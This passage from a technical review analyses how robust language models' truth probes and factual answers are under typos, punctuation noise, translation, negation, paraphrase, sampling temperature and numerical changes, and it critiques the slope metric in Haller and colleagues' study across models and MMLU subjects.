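| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
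| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

Measured by the non-linear probe, Gemma 3 4B is the most robust model and Llama 3.1 70B the least. Haller and colleagues suggest that as models get larger, their representations may become less robust while P(True) becomes slightly more robust. The evidence for both trends is weak. The 3B and 8B Llama models have almost the same slope for the non-linear probe, so the apparent loss of robustness with scale comes from the 70B model alone. The P(True) slope gets flatter from 3B to 70B on True-False but hardly changes on TruthfulQA (−1.29, −1.25 and −1.36).

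The unit of the slope is also unclear. Dividing perplexity and AUC by their standard deviations before fitting a line makes the slope equal to their correlation, which cannot go below −1. The non-linear probe's slope for Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU is −5.30, so Haller and colleagues must have used some other scaling, which they don't describe. They may have standardised the data across all models and then fitted a separate line for each.

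If so, a model's slope depends on its range of perplexities as well as on its loss of AUC. For example, two models' AUC could fall from 0.96 to 0.66 on the same perturbed statements. If the first model's perplexity rises from 20 to 120, its raw slope is −0.003. If the second predicts noisy text better, and its perplexity rises only from 10 to 35, its slope is −0.012. The second model would look four times as brittle, although both lost the same amount of AUC. Larger models usually predict text better, so this could partly explain why the 70B model's slope is steep.

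It cannot explain why that model's P(True) slope is so much flatter than its probe slope, because both slopes use the same perplexities. If the AUCs are also on the same scale, P(True) lost only about a quarter as much AUC as the non-linear probe. In that case, the model must have been able to tell true from false for many perturbed statements where the new probe could not.

The choice of layers may be to blame. In every model except the smallest, Haller and colleagues tested layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the second half of a 32-layer model fairly well, but Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so they tested nothing between layer 28 and the eighth from last. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that, by one measure, true and false statements were farthest apart at layer 33 of this model. The 70B model's hidden states are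 also twice as long as the 8B model's, which makes it easier for a probe to fit accidental patterns in a few thousand training statements.

Near-zero slopes are just as hard to interpret, because an AUC of 0.59 can drop by only 0.09 before it reaches chance, while an AUC of 0.98 can drop by 0.48. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUC on the original statements was 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. The 0.59 is probably the AUC for P(True), which has a slope of only −0.12, since the non-linear probe's slope of −0.71 is steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models.

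The same problem may affect models they kept. On TruthfulQA, the linear probe for Gemma 3 12B has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, so its AUC must have been almost identical for every version of the texts. The non-linear probe has a slope of −0.44 on the same texts. It is more plausible that the linear probe learned nothing and its AUC stayed at 0.5 throughout than that it worked equally well on clean and garbled text.

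OLMo 7B Base and OLMo 7B Instruct have similar slopes for the non-linear probe, but their P(True) slopes are −0.07 and −0.54. The base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so it may have been close to guessing even before the inputs were perturbed. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that instruction training changes how a model reads out what it represents. If so, P(True) can differ between two models whose hidden states contain much the same information.

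A fairer comparison would give every model's AUC on both the original dataset and the same perturbed dataset. The slope is more useful for comparing methods within one model than for ranking different models.

### Typos, punctuation and word order

For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, typos, punctuation and Yoda word order all reduced AUC roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. They could still reduce AUC through different mechanisms.

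A typo changes how the text divides into tokens as well as its spelling. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", a single token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". They gave models dictionary definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.93 for the 9B version and 0.95 for the 27B.

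They then looked for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that responded more strongly to typos than to clean text or to correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens. When they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most in the 2B model, accuracy dropped from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelled definitions and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean ones. The model seems to repair typos partly with the same neurons it uses to process ordinary words.

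Such repairs depend on context. In "The city of Surat is locxted in India", the other words make the misspelled one obvious, but they would not show which city was meant if "Surat" were misspelled. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar contrast on tasks other than factual recall. With typos in 20% of characters, a model with 0.8 billion parameters lost 12 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Its medical triage decisions changed in at most 3% of cases, because the patient descriptions contained several clues that pointed the same way. True-false statements are short and have little such redundancy.

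The same work found that heavy typos changed 16% of decisions for the 0.8B model, 8% for a 4B model in the same series and 6% for a 9B model from another series. These results and those of Tsuji and colleagues fit the P(True) slopes on True-False better than they fit the idea that larger models are more brittle. However, both experiments measured the models' answers, not how well a probe could read their hidden states.

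Punctuation noise can also hide the subject of a sentence. Inserting a mark every five characters turns "Surat" into "Sur!at" and "India" into "Ind-ia". Haller and colleagues acknowledge that users are unlikely to write like this, but they included such noise to make the text unfamiliar.

Yoda word order leaves every word intact, so a fall in AUC cannot come from an unreadable name and is better evidence that familiar phrasing itself matters. But it contributes little to the slope because it has only one version, while typos and punctuation come in several strengths. It also reverses the two halves of the fact. In the usual order, a model can recall Surat's country before it processes "India", but in "Located in India, the city of Surat is", it processes the country first and has to compare it with the city that follows.

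### Translation

Translating the True-False statements into French and Spanish barely changed their perplexity, but AUC fell more than expected from the other perturbations. Haller and colleagues conclude that representations can degrade even when the text stays close to the training data.

Perplexity may be a poor measure of familiarity across languages. It measures how predictable a sentence is, and a model trained on plenty of French will assign low perplexity to "La ville de Surat est située en Inde" even if very little of that French was about Surat. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, and tokenizers split languages differently, so equal values need not mean equal familiarity. Mistranslated names or terms could also account for some of the loss, and Haller and colleagues report no check of the translations.

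A later experiment reports exact AUCs and a smaller effect on probes. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,500 claims, each in English and seven other languages. They compared a linear probe with the model's own verdict, which they scored by how strongly the model preferred the token "TRUE" to "FALSE".

| | English | Average of the other seven languages |
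|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, AUC | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Model's verdict, AUC | 0.870 | 0.823 |

On average, the AUC of the model's verdict was about 0.046 lower outside English. The probe's AUC fell by 0.026, which Ahmad and colleagues attribute to weaker representations. The remaining 0.021 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) reflects information that the probe can find but the model fails to use in its answer. The gap varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B's verdict had an AUC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, hardly better than guessing, although the probe reached 0.871 on the same Arabic claims. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average gap between English and the other languages was only 0.014.

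To test whether the missing information was really there, Ahmad and colleagues tried to align each language's hidden states with the English ones. If hidden states are pictured as points on a sheet of paper, the Arabic points may form much the same pattern as the English ones, but shifted and rotated. The part of the model that produces the verdict separates true from false along the English direction, so it would then miss the difference in Arabic. Ahmad and colleagues used 750 claims in both languages to calculate the shift and rotation that brought the two patterns closest together. They then applied these to the hidden states in up to three layers while the model judged the other 750 claims.

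The correction only shifts and rotates points, which preserves all the distances between them, so it cannot add information about which claims are true. But it raised the AUC of Llama 3.2 3B in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. On average, it closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages. When Ahmad and colleagues scrambled the pairing between English claims and those in each other language before fitting the rotation, the average AUC fell well below that of the uncorrected models. The correction helped a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only slightly in Arabic, raising its AUC from 0.642 to 0.658.

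Several differences could explain why translation degraded Haller and colleagues' probes more than Ahmad and colleagues' probes. Ahmad and colleagues used different languages and took their translations from an existing dataset. They also asked the model whether each claim was true and read its hidden state just before it answered, whereas Haller and colleagues read the hidden state at the last token of a bare statement. Asking the question may make the model more likely to assess whether the claim is true.

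In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), probes on three models even scored higher outside English, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.99 on Hindi and on Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, but only 0.77 to 0.84 on English. The models probably don't know more facts in Hindi, so the English examples may just have been harder. On Hinglish, probes trained on one language usually scored within 0.05 of those trained on Hinglish itself, so a probe can still tell true from false after a change of language, without being retrained.

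### Negation

Negation barely changed perplexity. When Haller and colleagues retrained the probes, the linear probe held up as well as the non-linear one, but P(True) dropped noticeably.

The probe result seems to directly address Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion about their old probes. Because those probes made errors on negated statements, they concluded that the probes had probably found only a feature that accompanied truth in the training statements, rather than a representation of truth.

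But a probe trained only on negated statements can succeed even if the word "not" has no effect on the model's hidden states. If "Surat is not located in India" produced the same hidden state as "Surat is located in India", the new probe could keep the same AUC by swapping the two sides of its boundary, because negation flips every label. Its success therefore shows that the hidden states still indicate whether Surat is in India, but not that the model has determined whether the negated sentence is true. P(True) doesn't allow this shortcut, because the model's own answer has to reflect the "not".

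Models do at least register the negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) studied models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that probes on their middle layers could perfectly distinguish negated sentences from ordinary ones. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) used statements about cities and found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2's hidden states: one for whether the whole statement is true, one for whether the claim without "not" is true, and one for whether "not" is present. A probe trained only on negated statements could use either of the first two.

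A stricter test is to train a probe on ordinary statements and apply it to negated ones. Bao and colleagues did this for six topics, including cities, element symbols and inventors. They counted a topic as a success if AUC was above 0.5, which only requires beating chance. Probes succeeded on no topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B and all six for its instruction-trained version. Bao and colleagues therefore disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes fail on negated statements. They argue that simple probes work well enough, but weaker models represent truth differently in negated sentences.

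How well a probe handles negated statements also depends on the layer it was trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested each on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on ordinary statements but had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked well on both.

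They explain this with the two directions Bürger and colleagues described, a general one and one that reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction accounted for more in deeper layers. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so its two failures might have disappeared a few layers later. This does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers of a different model, LLaMA 30B.

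Their probes may have depended partly on wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested a classifier that used only the words of a statement, without a language model. It scored close to chance on most true-false datasets, so wording alone cannot explain why probes usually succeed. But when it was trained on ordinary statements about cities and tested on negated ones, its accuracy was 0.35. A probe that had learned to associate particular words with the label "true" could therefore score below chance on negated statements, regardless of what the language model represented.

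For simple facts about cities, then, the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B seem to represent truth in much the same way in sentences with and without "not". The drop in P(True) that Haller and colleagues found may come from a later step, when the model uses its representation of a negated sentence to choose between "correct" and "incorrect".

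## Which school and professional subjects hold up and which do not

The slopes in the previous section combine many kinds of fact. Haller and colleagues also calculated a separate slope for each MMLU subject, so we can compare how well a model's knowledge of different subjects, such as anatomy and history, holds up under noisy wording.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources. Some subjects come at several levels. For example, high school psychology has questions like those in the US Advanced Placement exams, while professional psychology uses practice questions for an exam that psychologists take to qualify.

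### The steepest and flattest slopes

The figures below are for the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B. A more negative slope means AUC falls faster as perplexity rises. Benchmark accuracy is how often the model picks the right option in the ordinary test.

| Subject | Slope | Original AUC | Benchmark accuracy | Original perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | −2.25 | 0.77 | 79% | 5.0 | 111 |
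| High school world history | −2.04 | 0.83 | 86% | 8.5 | 238 |
| High school European history | −2.03 | 0.83 | 76% | 8.3 | 247 |
| High school US history | −1.80 | 0.81 | 84% | 6.3 | 215 |
| Marketing | −0.79 | 0.91 | 90% | 15.4 | 27 |
| Sociology | −0.57 | 0.80 | 86% | 16.0 | 22 |
| High school geography | −0.48 | 0.80 | 79% | 15.2 | 20 |
| College mathematics | −0.19 | 0.52 | 33% | 6.5 | 38 |
| Virology | −0.05 | 0.59 | 51% | 15.2 | 22 |

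Haller and colleagues don't say whether they measured length in words or tokens. They also give no standard errors for individual subjects, so small differences between slopes mean little.

The paper describes marketing and sociology as robust and history as fragile. But the median slope across all 57 subjects is −0.69, and sociology's slope is only slightly flatter than that, while marketing's is slightly steeper. Marketing stands out because it has the highest original AUC.

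### Long questions and low starting points

The four subjects at the top of the table and professional law (average length 157, slope −1.42) are the only five with an average length above 100, and they have the five steepest slopes. Across all 57 subjects, length and steepness correlate at 0.76. Without those five, the correlation drops to about 0.4, which fits Haller and colleagues' remark that only the longest subjects show a clear effect.

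High school history questions are long because most quote a historical document. The model can often work out the answer from the document, so these questions test reading as well as stored knowledge. Punctuation noise damages the whole document, and the probe uses only the last token's hidden state, a couple of hundred words after the document begins. A steep slope for history could therefore mean that the model struggles to follow long, garbled text, even if its knowledge of history is as stable as its knowledge of geography.

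At the other end of the table, virology and college mathematics have original AUCs of 0.59 and 0.52, so close to chance that they have little room to fall. Seven subjects have an original AUC of 0.60 or less, including econometrics, formal logic and high school physics, and none of them has a slope steeper than −0.61. Haller and colleagues excluded a model that started this low from their comparison of model sizes but kept these subjects in their comparison of topics.

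A low starting AUC doesn't always mean that the model has little knowledge of a subject. Llama 3.1 8B answers 81% of the international law questions correctly, but the probe's AUC there is only 0.68. On virology the model gets 51%, about twice the rate from guessing. The probe may be missing something the model uses when it compares four options.

Some answer keys also contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual check of part of the benchmark that found a non-negligible share of errors. Wrong labels limit the AUC that even a perfect detector can reach. If a tenth of the claims labeled true are actually false and a tenth of those labeled false are true, a perfect detector will score only 0.90.

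### Comparing similar subjects

It is fairer to compare subjects that have short questions and similar starting AUCs. The last column of this table shows the slope multiplied by the original perplexity, for reasons explained below.

| Subject | Slope | Original AUC | Average length | Original perplexity | Slope × perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical genetics | −1.03 | 0.84 | 19 | 11.6 | −11.9 |
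| Anatomy | −1.01 | 0.84 | 20 | 10.1 | −10.2 |
| Clinical knowledge | −0.93 | 0.85 | 19 | 11.5 | −10.7 |
| World religions | −0.70 | 0.87 | 15 | 15.8 | −11.1 |
| Sociology | −0.57 | 0.80 | 22 | 16.0 | −9.1 |
| Philosophy | −0.49 | 0.79 | 22 | 18.8 | −9.2 |
| High school geography | −0.48 | 0.80 | 20 | 15.2 | −7.3 |

The three medical subjects have slopes about twice as steep as those of philosophy and geography. Neither length nor the floor at 0.5 can explain a gap of that size. The model's medical knowledge may be more fragile, possibly because medical terms often differ by only a letter or two. For example, a single typo can turn "ilium", a hip bone, into "ileum", a part of the intestine.

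However, the medical subjects also start with much lower perplexity. Fourteen subjects have an average length of at most 30 and an original AUC between 0.79 and 0.87. Among these, steepness and original perplexity correlate at −0.88, so perplexity alone accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in steepness.

The same arithmetic that distorts comparisons between models could explain much of this. If noise adds the same amount of surprise per token to every text, it multiplies perplexity by the same factor, so perplexity rises by fewer units where it starts low. Suppose that some level of punctuation noise doubles perplexity and lowers AUC by 0.1 in both anatomy and philosophy. Perplexity rises by 10.1 for anatomy and 18.8 for philosophy, which gives raw slopes of about −0.010 and −0.005 and makes anatomy look twice as brittle even though both subjects lose the same AUC.

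Multiplying each slope by the original perplexity roughly corrects for this, because the result estimates how much AUC falls each time perplexity rises by 100% of its starting value. On this measure, anatomy is only about 10% worse than philosophy. Professional medicine has the steepest slope but also the lowest perplexity, and it scores −11.2, slightly better than marketing at −12.2. World and European history still stand out as weak, at about −17, while geography remains among the more robust subjects.

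The correction assumes that the perturbations multiply perplexity by about the same factor in every subject. Haller and colleagues publish only the original perplexity for each subject, so their table can't be used to check this. The assumption is probably wrong for the long history questions, where one to five typos hardly change the average. As with models, AUCs before and after the same perturbation would be better evidence of which subjects hold up than slopes are. The comparison also doesn't control for other differences between subjects, such as how plausible the wrong options are and how many questions each subject has.

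### Correct answers and familiar wording

Haller and colleagues conclude from MMLU that getting a question right doesn't make the underlying representation more robust. AUC fell at least as fast on the questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as on the full set (see the previous section).

The subject table also shows that benchmark accuracy alone can't predict the slope. The model scores 86% on both sociology and world history, but their slopes are −0.57 and −2.04. It scores about 50% on both virology and professional law, but their slopes are −0.05 and −1.42. Length and floor effects contribute to both differences.

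The comparison of correct answers is less precise than it seems because some are correct by chance. The model's accuracy averages 68% over the 57 subjects. If it had learned some answers and picked at random among four options for the rest, it would have learned about 57% and gotten another 11% right by chance, or roughly one in six of its correct answers. Excluding those might give a flatter slope, but it's unlikely to reverse the result.

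Haller and colleagues treat a subject's original perplexity as a sign of how well the training data covers it. Electrical engineering has a high perplexity (19.3) and a slope of only −0.20, while US history has a low perplexity (6.3) and a slope of −1.80. They also infer that repeating a fact more often and in more varied ways in training "does little for robustness", although they think better data might help.

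The evidence doesn't support that inference well. The problems described above affect both examples, since electrical engineering starts at an AUC of 0.64 and the US history questions are ten times as long. The way the slope is calculated would also make low-perplexity subjects look fragile even if coverage made no difference.

Low perplexity may not indicate good coverage of a subject's facts. Long passages lower perplexity because each sentence helps to predict the next, and stock exam phrases lower it too. Counting six-token sequences in public training text doesn't solve the problem, because a few very common phrases can dominate the average count. By that measure, "global facts" has the most familiar wording of all 57 subjects, but Llama 3.1 8B answers only 42% of its questions correctly.

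More importantly, comparing subjects can't show what would happen if a model saw the same facts in many more forms, which is the kind of coverage that seems most likely to help. The subjects don't differ in this respect, since training text probably contains very few questions on any of them with a stray mark every five characters.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but tend to make other models answer wrongly. Fine-tuning question-answering models on such paraphrases improved their accuracy on reworded questions. This suggests that varied wording in the training data can make answers more robust, although fine-tuning on selected paraphrases is not the same as pretraining on more text.

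### Rewording questions in six subjects

Typos and stray punctuation can make a question hard for anyone to read. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, made more natural changes to 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each question. One used entirely different wording, and the other described the main people, places or concepts indirectly instead of naming them. For example, an indirect version of a question about Surat might call the city "the Indian city known for cutting most of the world's diamonds".

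Six models answered all three versions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B. Reddy and Karmakar report results by subject only for the indirect versions. The table averages these results across the six models and adds the probe slopes from Haller and colleagues for comparison.

| Subject | Original accuracy | Indirect accuracy | Change (points) | Probe slope, Llama 3.1 8B |
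|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 63.5% | 43.7% | −19.8 | −1.42 |
| Moral scenarios | 61.5% | 41.6% | −19.8 | −1.29 |
| College computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | −13.5 | −0.74 |
| High school biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | −8.3 | −1.16 |
| High school mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | −5.1 | −0.38 |
| High school US history | 82.3% | 80.2% | −2.1 | −1.80 |

History has the steepest probe slope of the six subjects but the smallest loss of accuracy. This supports the idea that its slope has more to do with long, garbled passages than with fragile historical knowledge. An indirect description in the question may do little harm if the quoted document stays readable. Law and moral scenarios do badly on both measures. Mathematics does well on both, but its original accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

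These results are very uncertain because each subject has only about 17 questions. If GPT-4o wrote a faulty version of one question and all six models got it wrong, the subject's accuracy could fall by 6 points. Three such questions would account for nearly all of the drop in law. Legal questions may be especially easy to spoil, because the right answer can depend on one detail of the case. The moral scenarios subject is also an odd test of factual knowledge, since its questions ask whether characters have behaved wrongly.

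Reddy and Karmakar report an average original accuracy of 61.5% in their results by model but 66.0% in their results by subject, although both should cover the same answers. The average drop is therefore either 7.0 or 11.5 points. Nearly all of the published scores are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that they used 96 questions, or 16 per subject. The exceptions are the original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which fit 102 questions and may come from a separate run. This casts doubt on the finding that GPT-4o lost nothing when the wording became indirect. DeepSeek-R1's original accuracy of 29% is also implausibly low for a strong reasoning model, so the software may have failed to extract its answers.

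Reddy and Karmakar attribute the large drops in law and ethics to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the questions during training and partly memorised their wording. Contamination may well inflate MMLU scores, but it doesn't explain the differences between these six subjects. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for nine questions from each of the 57 subjects and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. The rates were lower for the categories that contain law (12.7%) and moral scenarios (10.3%). Science and technology subjects had the highest rate, 18.1%, but mathematics and biology lost much less accuracy than law did.

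### Rewording and stronger models

Average accuracy can change little even when many answers change. If a model misses ten questions it used to get right but correctly answers ten others it used to miss, its accuracy stays the same.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question and had the models choose the most probable token at every step, to rule out most random variation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when judged by its most common result across all versions of each question. Yet the most common result differed from the original one for 13.9% of the questions, and the paraphrases did not all lead to the same result for 29.7%.

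These figures overstate how often the model lost a correct answer. Faghih and colleagues sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a model that gives a wrong answer to one version and declines to answer another also counts as inconsistent. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since human checkers agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing as the original. If 4% are faulty, a question with five paraphrases has an 18% chance of including at least one faulty paraphrase.

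Larger models were more consistent. On TruthfulQA, the most common result differed from the original result for 21.9% of questions with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and 13.7% with the 32-billion-parameter version.

The gap is wider on the difficult paraphrases from Yu and colleagues, who reworded questions that each model had answered correctly and counted how many it then got wrong. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, Llama 3.1 8B got 36.5% of these questions wrong after one paraphrase, and GPT-5 got 8.3% wrong. With five paraphrases per question, Llama got at least one wrong for 80.9% of the questions, and GPT-5 for 17.6%.

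GPT-5's errors were concentrated in a minority of questions. If every question had the same 8.3% risk of failure with each paraphrase, about 35% of questions would have failed on at least one of five paraphrases. Most of the facts GPT-5 got right therefore seem to survive rewording well, while a smaller group is much less stable. These losses may be overestimated, because the training rewarded paraphrases that made a model fail but that an AI judge accepted. That could favour subtle changes of meaning that the judge missed.

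*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on MMLU and five other multiple-choice tests. It used three kinds of paraphrase, as well as heavy typos in which each word had a 50% chance of being altered.

| Model | Original accuracy | With typos | Worst kind of paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 68.3% |
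| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 45.3% |

On MMLU alone, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by only about 2%. GPT-5 lost as much accuracy to typos as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did, but GPT-5 ran with almost no step-by-step reasoning, so its results probably understate what it can do. With reasoning, Claude's average loss from the three most harmful changes to words fell modestly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Romanou and colleagues don't break these results down by MMLU subject, so it isn't known whether the stronger models' answers are also less stable in law than in history.

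GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer the leading models. The closest evidence on their successors comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and others on elementary tasks such as counting objects, sorting lists and following simple instructions. The researchers wrote four versions of each task by changing names, clause order or image layout, then calculated how often a model would get all four versions right four times each.

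GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of individual prompts correctly and passed this stricter test on 92.4% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%, respectively. Most of the wrong answers involved images. The nine best models passed the stricter test on 83–97% of text-only tasks.

These tasks require little factual knowledge, and the right answer can differ between versions, so the results can't be compared directly with those on reworded facts. Kelly and colleagues also selected prompts that had made earlier models fail, which makes the test harder than ordinary use. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.5% of prompts right on all four attempts, almost the same as its accuracy on a single attempt, so when it failed, it usually failed on the same version every time.

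## Facts involving numbers

Two experiments seem to give conflicting results about numbers. Fastowski and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers to numerical questions are more robust to random sampling than answers to other questions. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) report that even leading proprietary models lose up to 62% accuracy when the numbers in a claim change.

The results are compatible because the experiments test different abilities. Fastowski and colleagues disturb how a model draws an answer from memory. Aarnes and Setty give the model a text and a claim, and test whether it detects a figure in the claim that doesn't match the text.

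### A score for robustness to temperature

Fastowski and colleagues' Factual Robustness Score (FRS) combines a fact's breaking temperature t, where accuracy first drops below half, with the entropy H of the original answer, averaged over its tokens:

f = (1 − H)^d · (t + 1) − H / (t + 1)

FRS = (f + 1) / (f + 2)

The first term of f rewards a confident answer that persists at high temperatures, and the second subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The exponent d controls how much initial uncertainty counts. Because f has a lowest possible value of −1 and no upper limit, the second formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1.

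If H is 0.2, t is 1 and d is 1, then f = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 / 2 = 1.5, and the FRS is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71. If the same fact broke only at temperature 2, the score would be 0.77. If it did not break even at temperature 2, the highest tested, Fastowski and colleagues would give it a score of 1.

The study tested five models on 1,000 correctly answered questions from each of three collections: SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. The models saw no supporting text. The table gives the average scores.

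| Model | d = 1 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.761 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 | 0.663 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.855 | 0.740 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.935 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.923 | 0.875 |

Larger models scored higher within each family, but the 3B Qwen model scored higher than the 8B Llama model. The averages depend heavily on how many facts never broke. A fact that breaks can score at most 0.8. Qwen 2.5 14B averaged 0.935, so at least two thirds of its facts did not break even at temperature 2.

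The low Llama scores may have little to do with facts, because the two Llama models seem to be unusually sensitive to temperature in general. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 for 13 models. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, these two lost 30 and 38 percentage points, while none of the others lost more than 12.

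Moderate temperatures hardly affect other models. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four newer open-weight models answered 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point.

The effect of temperature also depends on whether the software excludes improbable tokens before sampling. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that changing only this rule reduced the share of benchmark issues one model resolved from 62% to zero. A model's breaking temperature therefore applies only to the sampling settings used to measure it.

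### Why numerical answers hold up

Fastowski and colleagues trained a small classifier to sort questions by type of answer. For each model, they then took the 1,000 facts with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. If the type of fact made no difference, about half of each type would be in the top group. For numerical questions, the share in the top group was 64.8% in Llama 3.2 3B and reached 72.9% in another model. For locations, it reached 64.9%. Questions about the names of people or groups were the least robust in every model.

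Fastowski and colleagues suggest that numbers are robust because they are short. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, it gets a one-token answer right 80% of the time but a four-token answer only 41% of the time, which is below the breaking threshold. But length can't be the whole explanation, because numbers were still the most robust type in the Qwen models. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a year takes four tokens.

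The scoring may also favour numbers. A sampled answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer, and the model must stop after five tokens. "Bohr" is wrong if the reference is "Niels Bohr", whereas a year usually has only one written form. Under perturbation, the model may therefore seem to lose some names when its answer still refers to the right person.

For the most robust models, the top group is also somewhat arbitrary. At least 2,000 of Qwen 2.5 14B's 3,000 facts must have a perfect score, and Fastowski and colleagues don't explain how they chose 1,000 of them. If they chose facts in the order of the question collections, differences between the collections could look like differences between types of fact. The 64.8% for Llama 3.2 3B is probably less affected, because the model's lower average suggests fewer perfect scores.

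Finally, the experiment includes only facts that a model already answers correctly, so it can't show that models recall numbers more accurately than names. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o on equal numbers of temporal, relational, quantity and geographic facts. Temporal and relational facts produced the most errors, and mixed-up dates, such as a date of death given as a date of birth, were among the most common. A model could answer relatively few date questions correctly but be confident in those answers.

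### Changing the numbers in a claim

Aarnes and Setty used QuanTemp, a collection of real claims about numbers from fact-checking organisations, each paired with a text that serves as evidence. They removed the fact-checkers' summaries, which could give away the verdict, and kept 260 true and 604 false claims. The model reads the claim and the evidence and answers true or false. It doesn't need to have learned the fact, because the evidence should contain the relevant figure.

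They altered the claims in six ways. Three of these have one version that keeps a true claim true and another that makes it false.

| Alteration | Original | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelled out | 12 | twelve | fifteen |
| Approximated | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Given as a range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
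| Replaced at random | 100,000 | | 423,823 |
| Masked | 90,000 | | ###### |
| Made negative | 4% | | -4% |

The next table shows how often (in per cent) six of the models gave the right verdict on claims that were originally true. Where there are two figures, the first is for versions that stay true and the second for versions that become false. The prompts contained no examples, and only GPT-5 and o3 reasoned before answering.

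| Model | Unaltered | Spelled out | Approximated | Range | Replaced | Negative | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 77 / 86 | 75 / 94 | 73 / 92 | 89 | 33 | 20 |
| o3 | 76 | 77 / 85 | 75 / 89 | 78 / 91 | 89 | 25 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 80 / 84 | 61 / 95 | 44 / 93 | 97 | 55 | 26 |
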